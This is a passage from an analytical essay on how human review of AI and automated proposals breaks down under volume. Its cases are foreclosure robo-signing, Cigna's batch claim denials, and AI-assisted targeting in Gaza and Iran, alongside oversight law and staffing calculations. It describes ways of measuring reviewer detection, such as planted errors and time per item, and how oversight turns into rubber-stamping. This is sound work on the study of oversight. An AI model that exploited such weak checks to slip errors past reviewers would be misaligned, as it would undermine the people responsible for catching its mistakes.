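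Stephan estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At that pace, 400 documents would take 33 to 67 hours. Fitting them into an eight-hour day would leave an average of 72 seconds each. The 400 included other papers, such as deeds, so he may have spent longer on affidavits and almost no time on the rest.

His review could catch one type of error. If the lawyers who drafted an affidavit had entered a balance that differed from GMAC's records, he might well have refused to sign. But he would still have signed if they had attached the wrong mortgage or if the records themselves were wrong. The judge relied on his oath, but he said he relied on the lawyers for accuracy. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, a Chase employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge" of the facts.

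Other signers knew even less. The Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts* describes 150 depositions in which some bank workers could not define "affidavit" and several admitted they knew what they signed was false. The lawyer who collected the depositions was defending 3,000 homeowners, so the workers are not a random sample of signers. Banks replied that most of the borrowers had defaulted. Even if that is true, the signing was not a check, because the signers would have approved a false affidavit just as readily.

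In this case, the crisis seems to have sent far more documents through a check that was already weak. Marketplace's *"Robo-signing" comes under scrutiny* (2010) reported that so much foreclosure paperwork was coming in that it overwhelmed the companies that manage mortgages, and that Ally had halted foreclosures and evictions in 23 states. But the volume cannot fully explain the poor checking. A Florida court had already penalised a lender over GMAC's affidavits in May 2006, before the worst of the crisis. Stephan testified that he worked the same way in June 2010 as in August 2009, although his workload had fallen. Even 6,000 documents a month left him less than two minutes for each, so the drop may have been too small to change how he worked. In July 2011, after the scandal, Reuters identified at least six known robo-signers who had each signed thousands of mortgage assignments in recent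 months.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, reached a settlement with the federal government and 49 states worth about $25 billion, much of it in relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. The settlement required servicers to give employees reasonable time to verify affidavits and to have independent staff check a statistically valid sample at least every quarter. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste, although Stephan had testified that his pay did not depend on volume.

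### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The health insurer Cigna had a large volume of claims but no crisis. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX, which Cigna had used for more than a decade, compared each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and sent mismatches to a doctor to deny. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

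In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found that the test had been justified.

The 1.2 seconds drew most of the attention, but the missing file matters more. If the doctors saw only a mismatch between two codes, they couldn't have told a wrong denial from a right one, however long they looked. The case also shows why refusals are a poor sign of independence. The doctors refused every patient in that queue, and they were agreeing with the software each time.

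Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received their care, so only payment was at stake. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. He was right about the staffing, since spending six minutes on each of 300,000 denials would occupy nearly 90 full-time doctors for those two months.

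Coverage depended on more than the codes in van Terheyden's case. His letter said that his test was not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgement, and a doctor who read the records disagreed with it. If coverage depended only on the codes, Muney's defence would work, a second of review would be enough, and the doctor's signature would add nothing. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would struggle to comply with state law. In 2023, Cigna members brought a class action in California over the same practice, The Hospitalist reported.

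Rubber-stamping therefore doesn't need a surge. Cigna saved money by leaving the review out, and a quiet month would not have restored it.

### Four ways to measure it

An institution can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors. It adds proposals it knows are wrong to the queue, makes sure they cannot take effect, and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airports have long done this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used the same method.

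Planting errors takes little of the reviewers' time, even in a crisis. The ten reviewers in the earlier example receive 3,200 proposals over eight hours. If the institution adds 32 planted errors, reviewing them at 90 seconds each takes 48 minutes of the team's 80 hours. Reviewers who still catch 80% will refuse about 26 of them, while reviewers whose detection rate has fallen to 33% will refuse about 11, a difference too large to be chance.

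The result covers only the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a text by a general-purpose AI system can mislead without any false statements, for example by leaving out evidence. A slanted summary is much harder to plant than a false date. Planting also makes errors more common, which may lead reviewers to look harder. If one proposal in 1,000 is normally wrong, planting errors in another 1% makes them about eleven times as frequent. The measured rate would then overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, although an institution that planted errors all the time would keep the extra attention.

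A second, blind review can find errors that nobody thought of. Another person judges a random sample of approved proposals, with plenty of time and without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's recommendation. But errors are rare among approvals, so the sample has to be large. In the example, a second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors would find about one among 200 approvals from a calm period and three among 200 from the crisis, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 from each period, the counts would be about 10 and 31, but full reviews of the crisis sample alone would take 200 hours. This makes the method more useful after a crisis than during one. It also fails to find errors that both reviewers tend to miss. Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because they can be rare. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

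The easiest measure is time per item, which the system's logs usually contain. The institution first finds out how quickly a careful person can open and read a case, then looks for approvals that took less time. Cigna's denials would clearly fail this test. Stephan's 72 seconds might be long enough to compare a few figures, but not to read the whole affidavit and its attachments. A time above the minimum doesn't prove that the reviewer read the case, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and some will if a supervisor starts enforcing the minimum.

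An institution can also compare its refusal rate with its workload. If the share of wrong proposals stays the same, the refusal rate should not fall as the queue grows. In the example, it falls from 2.3% of proposals in calm periods to 1.0% in the crisis, assuming that reviewers never refuse a sound proposal. The examiners Frakes and Wasserman studied handled much the same mix of applications after each promotion, but a crisis changes the cases as well as the workload. If the AI system made 2.4 times as many mistakes in the crisis, the refusal rate would stay at 2.3% even though detection fell from 80% to 33%. Planted errors avoid this problem because the institution decides how many there are and how hard they are to spot.

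### What the law demands of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

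These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the first date from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

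The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article limits how many cases a person may review or says how long a review must take. A court could still decide that oversight is not "effective", or that support is not "necessary support", if a reviewer has only seconds for each case.

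Article 26 sets one deadline. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect. The deadline limits how late police may make the request but sets no minimum time for considering it.

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This doubles the number of checks, which strains staff in a surge. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate.

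Proving a breach will be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that automation bias is hard to prove because, for many decisions, nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would help, since whoever plants them knows the right answer, but the Act does not require it.

Data protection law applies to decisions rather than systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under regulators' guidance, a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from this rule, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The UK's rule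 for police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". That wording came fully into force in February 2026.

Such rules give organisations a reason to overstate their reviews. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the UK's rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person reviews the decision and has the discretion to alter it, but do apply if that person merely rubber-stamps it. An organisation that can pass off a rubber stamp as a review escapes those rules, and the people affected lose safeguards such as the right to contest an automated decision. Britain's data protection regulator found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026). Its study of more than 30 employers found that they often relied solely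 on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

Guidance comes closer to the tests described above. A May 2026 checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk is high. According to DLA Piper, the checklist covers whether an organisation keeps logs, tracks performance indicators and investigates the causes of failures. An organisation could use those logs and indicators to measure how time per item and refusals change with load.

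The exceptions matter most in a crisis. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not govern the choice of targets in a war. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46* shows that in an urgent threat to public security or to people's lives, police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system without the usual prior authorisation, before anyone has finished assessing whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 14 still applies, but perhaps no one has yet checked that a person can oversee the system. British police may also withhold some safeguards for reasons such as public security, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

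Rules can cap the number of cases a person reviews. US federal rules allow a laboratory technician who screens smear tests for cancer to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which averages just under five minutes a slide. The maximum is not meant to be a target, and laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the slides that the technician finds normal. Congress ordered workload limits in 1988, after newspapers reported on laboratories that rushed the work. Slides beyond the technicians' limit have to wait. A smear test can usually wait a few days, which may be why laboratories have such a rule and emergency services don't.

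### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight required. They defer to bad recommendations, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision less accurate. The requirement still reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed algorithms they could not otherwise defend. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the system.

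The first half of Green's argument is too strong as a general rule, since even Yan's untrained participants stopped most of the unrequested actions. Johann Laux, one of the two researchers on automation bias, agreed in a 2023 article that overseers are often unreliable, but concluded that institutions should build distrust of them into the design, for example by having them justify their decisions and decide collectively. The second half is harder to answer, because the doctor's signature on Cigna's letters did make the denials look like medical judgements. Green's demand for evidence also seems right, even if one rejects his pessimism. An agency could meet much of it by publishing how often its reviewers catch planted errors at both normal and surge workloads, since results from a calm week would be a poor guide to performance in a crisis.

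In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person overseeing an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. She compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

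A later case fits her idea well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the driver had been looking at a phone, and the federal investigation blamed both that distraction and Uber's poor safeguards against it. A person can be badly placed to prevent an accident and still be partly at fault. Some personal responsibility may also make reviewers more careful.

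The person closest to a decision does not always take all the blame. Newspapers made Stephan famous, but the banks paid the $25 billion, and Cigna is the defendant in the class action over PXDX. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how many denials each doctor had signed, which made it hard to present the failure as one employee's carelessness. Stephan kept no log of what he signed, and his workload figures were estimates he gave under questioning. A reviewer who approves 400 proposals an hour in an emergency would be better protected from blame with a record of how many arrived, how long each review took, and who set the pace.

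## Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

War meets the argument's conditions because software proposes targets, commanders want more of them quickly, and an officer must approve each one. War is also hard to check from outside because armies announce how many targets they have hit but rarely how they approved them. The public record therefore consists mostly of anonymous testimony and short official replies.

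### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in the Israeli magazine +972, based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as an AI system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, they said, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. According to the officers, army staff checked several hundred markings by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 10% were wrong. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

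The officers said they used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker whose phone use resembled a militant's. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. The army has not said how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

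The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that an attack would be lawful. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so a strict directive and a 20-second habit could coexist. But the officers also said their superiors had approved the habit, which contradicts the military's account. Logs of which files each analyst opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but they are not public.

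Even if the officers are right, the number of targets explains only part of their haste, because a policy had made the list long. They say the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders but extended it to every member of Hamas's armed wing after the group's attack of 7 October 2023. Superiors then pressed for more targets.

Longer reviews also appear to have been possible. One officer told the Guardian, which had access to the same testimony, of handling dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Ninety approvals at that pace take half an hour. The officer may have needed the rest of the day for other steps in the same strikes, but 100 officers could have given all 37,000 names half an hour each in about 23 eight-hour days. An army at war could probably find 100 officers for a job it considered important, so the 20-second reviews seem to reflect how much checking the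 army thought a target deserved more than how much it could do.

### From detection to strike order in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets using the Maven Smart System, software Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed.

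Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search the video and images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person confirms or corrects the label. Once a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those hand-offs were slow, but each gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

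Large language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, summarize documents and answer analysts' questions. Reports disagree about how much more they did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on former officers and people familiar with the bombing, says that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that people had compiled the list of fixed targets over decades.

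Central Command says that people make every final decision about what to strike. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House claimed all the targets were legitimate military ones, though news media showed destroyed civilian buildings. Critics complain that people approved targets without checking them, so none of the allegations about Iran contradicts Central Command's statement.

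The best public figure on staffing comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but its figures measure speed and staff, not how many wrong targets reviewers catch.

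Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first ran the Maven project, said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven had taken over all the gathering and none of the analysis, about 60 people could have done the work of 2,000. Compared with those 60, a cell of 20 would do a third as much human analysis for the same output. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, and the software does some of the analysis itself, so this is only a hint that Maven reduced human analysis as well as clerical work.

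The strikes hit a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but officers did not review the targets at that pace. They could approve fixed targets such as bases and factories days or years before the first strike. The reviewers of those targets had more time than the pace of the strikes suggests, so haste alone does not easily explain how a school ended up among the first day's targets.

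### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in the southern city of Minab. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US targeting database still listed the school as part of the base when the war began.

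In July 2026, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarised press reports about the site in a letter to the Pentagon. According to those reports, an analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Over the next few years, others reviewed the site several times without correcting the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target."

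*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, relays what three anonymous sources told CNN. In the last stage before the war and for weeks afterward, they said, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update every target entry, so they started with the missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, including some that were ten years old. Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two of the sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency," Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

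Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. The sources didn't know whether anyone had requested one for Minab.

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157, while Iranian state media reported 182. It isn't entirely clear what the planners thought they were hitting. Most accounts say they thought it was part of the naval base, but a person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory.

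The Pentagon has not released its investigation. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week of the strike. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and Central Command held on to them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures that "went back years" and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

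In October, Bloomberg reported that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News's summary of the Bloomberg story, the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

Other official bodies have taken positions without it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence." The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was responsible, but said he did not think anyone could write a conclusive report.

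Many articles and letters repeat the story, which makes it look better supported than it is. The senators were citing the press. The account of the bypassed warnings comes from CNN's three sources, and the finding about AI comes from Bloomberg's. The satellite images are stronger evidence because anyone can compare them. They show that the school had been visibly separate for a decade.

### Haste, or a bad database and a command decision

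On one reading, Minab fits the argument about crises, because leaders demanded targets faster than analysts could check them and some went through unchecked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators' time to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made." The Pentagon had also cut back its means of checking. ProPublica reported in March that Hegseth's department had dissolved its civilian-protection mission, which had opened a new centre only a few years before.

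Bartolucci and Vivo's busy reviewer also lets some proposals through unread, but only those least likely to be wrong. The analysts reportedly ranked targets by the threat they posed to US forces. That order is sensible for protecting troops, but it is poor for finding errors because it put a ten-year-old entry for a building, a likely place for a mistake, last.

On the other reading, haste and AI had little to do with the strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that it probably reflected a common human error in wartime. The database had been wrong since about 2016, and several reviews failed to correct it during years when nobody was in a hurry. Extra minutes would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the old entry. Albergotti makes this point about the final check before the strike, and Cigna's doctors had the same problem. The senators add that the administration had spent weeks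 planning the war. Unlike a blackout or a storm, the attack came when the United States chose, so its commanders were short of time partly by choice.

Their shortfall depends on which targets they needed to check. Suppose, to use invented figures, that fifty analysts each take two hours to check one fixed site against recent images. They would need five working days to check 1,000 sites, enough for the first day, and 13 weeks to check 13,000, the number of targets that US and Israeli forces had struck after a month. Many of the 13,000 were probably moving targets that nobody could have checked in advance. But weeks of planning should have been enough to check the opening list, if somebody had put it ahead of the rest. Commanders could also have held back any target whose entry was out of date.

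The bad database explains why the entry was wrong, but the second reading, the rush for targets, explains why nobody corrected it in February 2026. If CNN's sources are right, the databases alerted users that the check was missing, and commanders with the authority to wait decided not to. The second reading is therefore closer to the immediate cause, although the pressure for targets makes the commanders' decision easier to understand.

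AI's role is unproven. The leaked phrase "overreliance on AI" could mean that software ranked the school for attack, that it summarised the old file without flagging its age, or that officers assumed the software had already done the checking. People put the site on the list long before Maven existed. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of images would have revealed the school.

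The best argument that Maven played an indirect role concerns the pace of the strikes. If Maven made a tenfold increase possible, about 100 targets would have been struck on the first day without it, and a low-priority building with an outdated entry might well not have been among them. The building could still have come up as a target in the following weeks, but by then somebody might have looked at a recent picture.

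Overload can also lead to disaster without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience such deaths often came "from false assumptions that go unchallenged," and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

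A less known incident from the same war involved AI more directly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, which the military had used AI to prepare, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces began planning to act on it. The episode ended as a close call, so not every AI error went unchecked, even in the middle of the war.

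### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

One case cannot show whether AI makes target approval worse in general, and the US used AI in strikes well before Iran. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published with Airwars in The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also reports that the military fielded many of these systems years earlier than the public knew, so AI's role in older strikes remains unclear.

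A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not show that AI caused it. The number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the fighting on the ground can all change in the same years. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare deaths per strike with those from similar strikes that didn't, but the military doesn't publish that information. Without it, the opposite claim, that AI has made strikes more precise, also lacks support. Shabibi's criticism of Maven's advocates is better supported than the headline about deaths.

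AI's role is clearer in an older strike that Shabibi describes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander had only one detection to assess, but was in the middle of a raid and had little time to find out who was in the vehicle. Urgency can therefore weaken a check even when volume is low.

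Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning agrees with the officers' testimony about Gaza, but an expert's judgement of a risk is weaker evidence than a record of how someone approved a target.

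### How much of the argument the war record supports

The two wars support the argument's five claims unevenly.

| Claim | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals multiply | Anonymous officers: up to 37,000 people marked. The military denies using AI to identify militants | Published and undisputed: over 1,000 targets struck in a day. How many AI proposed is disputed |
| Reviewers' time does not keep up | No figures on staff | Anonymous sources: analysts could not update every entry |
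| Each proposal gets less time or waits | Anonymous officers: about 20 seconds each. The military says analysts examine each target | Anonymous sources: low-priority entries got no update and did not wait |
| Less time means fewer errors caught | Not measured | Not measured |
| Approval continues after checking stops | Anonymous officers say so. The military disputes it | Anonymous sources: commanders bypassed warnings. Official findings unreleased |

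The first claim has the most support, but in both wars the number of targets grew because leaders wanted more, and AI made the larger number achievable. Israel's army widened the category of people it would attack, and the Pentagon pressed its staff for targets. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with military success. If so, the demand for proposals may have no natural limit, since leaders may ask for a longer list each time the process gets faster. By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the US had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran.

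Neither war provides direct evidence for the fourth claim. Lavender's 10% error rate describes the list before review, and nobody has reported what share of those errors the officers caught. There is no public error rate for Iran. The evidence that hurried people miss more comes from patent offices and hospital wards, and applying it to targeting officers is reasonable but untested.

On the fifth claim, both accounts describe rubber-stamping. The Israeli officers would have approved a man whether he was a fighter or a rescue worker, and the American commanders, relying on an outdated entry, would have approved the building in Minab whether it held sailors or children.

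The Israeli officers said that their superiors had authorised them to skip the deeper check, and the American commanders reportedly saw the warnings and went ahead. Both groups knew what they were leaving out, so neither case fits the usual picture of a tired reviewer who stops reading without noticing. More reviewers or better-rested ones would change little where the people in charge have decided that checking can be skipped.

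The investigation of Minab could show who made that decision and how many other targets it covered. So far it has not helped the commanders best able to use it. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, while other commanders went on choosing targets in Iran.

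## Adding reviewers during a surge

If reviewers would check decisions properly given enough time, the obvious remedy is to add more reviewers. How well this works depends mostly on whether the extra people learned the job before the crisis and how many other institutions need them at the same time.

### Forty-seven reviewers or fifty-eight

In the earlier example, 400 proposals arrive each hour and a full review takes six minutes. That is 2,400 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 40 reviewers busy without a break. A team of 40 would run at a utilisation of 1, so the team needs more than 40 reviewers.

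The square-root staffing rule estimates how many more. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain, random arrivals make the amount of work fluctuate by roughly the square root of its average. The spare capacity should be of the same order:

reviewers = *R* + β√*R*

Here *R* is the load, measured as the number of people it would keep constantly busy. The manager chooses β, and a higher value means shorter waits. With *R* at 40 and β at 1, the rule gives 46.3, which rounds up to 47 reviewers. In calm periods *R* is 7 and the same β gives 9.6, so the original team of ten was about the right size.

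With 47 reviewers, utilisation would be 85%. On the standard assumptions about random arrivals and review times, about one proposal in five would wait, for just under a minute on average. Keeping utilisation at 70%, its level in calm periods, would require 58 reviewers, and about one proposal in 200 would wait. Paying 11 more salaries seems expensive for such a small reduction in waiting.

The better reason to have 58 is that nobody knows the size of a crisis in advance. The rule covers random variation around an average that the manager has forecast correctly. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman, in *Dimensioning Large Call Centers*, found that approximations of this kind give the best staffing level exactly or miss it by one agent. That accuracy is of little use if the forecast is wrong. If 500 proposals arrive each hour instead of 400, the load is 50, a team of 47 falls steadily behind, and the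 rule gives 58.

An institution that cannot find 37 more reviewers still gains a lot from adding ten. With full reviews in order of arrival, a total of twenty reviewers would cut the longest wait in the eight-hour crisis from 24 hours to eight, and thirty would cut it to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

### Sharing reviewers between offices

Larger teams need less spare capacity in proportion to their load. With β at 1, the rule's spare capacity is 38% of the load when the load is 7, 16% when it is 40 and 5% when it is 400. With separate offices, a reviewer in one may sit idle while a queue builds up in another. A shared pool avoids this, and busy spells in one office tend to coincide with quiet ones in another.

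Suppose twenty offices like the one in the example pool their 200 reviewers. If a crisis strikes one office, the total load rises from 140 to 173. Under the rule, the pool then needs 187 reviewers, so it can give every proposal a full review. If the crisis strikes two offices, the load is 206 and the backlog starts to grow. If it strikes all twenty, the load is 800 and utilisation is 4, the same as for a single office in a crisis. The pool would then need 829 reviewers, which is fewer than the 940 that twenty separate offices would need but more than the 200 it has.

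Pandemics, market crashes and attacks on widely used software tend to strike every office at once. An institution could share reviewers with a field whose crises come at other times, but those reviewers would know less about the institution's cases.

### Where the extra people could come from

An institution has five main ways to find 37 more reviewers.

| Source | Delay before it helps | Likely detection rate | Cost in calm periods |
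|---|---|---|---|
| Standing reserve | Minutes to hours | Same as the regular team, if they practise | 37 full salaries |
| Staff cross-trained from other jobs | Hours | Nearly the same, if they review regularly | A few hours of practice a month each |
| Reviewers borrowed from another office | Hours to days, if both offices have agreed on access and rules | Good on familiar cases, lower on others | Small, but the lender must have people to spare |
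| Longer shifts | None | Falls as people tire | None |
| Emergency hiring | Months for complex work | Low at first | None, but training takes up experienced reviewers' time in the crisis |

The detection rates are judgements, because the audits of pandemic hiring measured speed and calls answered, not errors caught. Longer shifts are the easiest option to arrange but add the least review time. Moving from eight hours to twelve gives each person 50% more time, but the example needs more than four times the original amount.

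Newcomers' detection rate matters as much as their number. Suppose the institution adds 37 people who each take six minutes per proposal but catch only half of the wrong proposals, while the original ten reviewers still catch 80%. The combined team would catch 56% and miss about 5 errors an hour. That is better than the 7.8 that ten hurried reviewers miss, but more than twice the 2.3 that 47 experienced reviewers would miss. If the newcomers caught only about 20%, hiring them would not help, because the original ten could catch just as many errors alone by rushing.

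Planting errors, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends, can reveal a trainee's detection rate before the crisis and show when the trainee is ready to count towards review capacity.

### Unemployment claims in 2020

In March 2020, US states made 97% of first unemployment payments within three weeks, but by June the share had fallen below 60%, according to Martin, Surani and colleagues in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*. Most of the work did not involve AI, but it had the same structure as the ten-reviewer example. Software approved the simple claims and sent the rest to people, and a shock hit every state in the same weeks.

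The six states audited in the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024) hired quickly as new claims tripled from 1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 5.3 million in the second. Average staffing per state more than doubled, from 873 to 2,060. Yet the share of payments made on time fell to 72% in the second quarter and 51% in the third, even though new claims had dropped back to 1.9 million by then. Part of this decline arises because each claim is counted only when the state pays it, so clearing old claims lowers that quarter's on-time share.

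New York had increased its staff fivefold by September and paid only 41% of claims on time that quarter. Rhode Island's staff shrank from 239 to 153 over eighteen months, and it paid 95% on time. The states in the worst trouble had the most reason to hire, so these figures don't show that hiring slowed New York down, but they do show that headcount is a poor guide to capacity. The federal agency in charge replied to the auditors that no level of staffing could have handled a 3,000% rise in claims.

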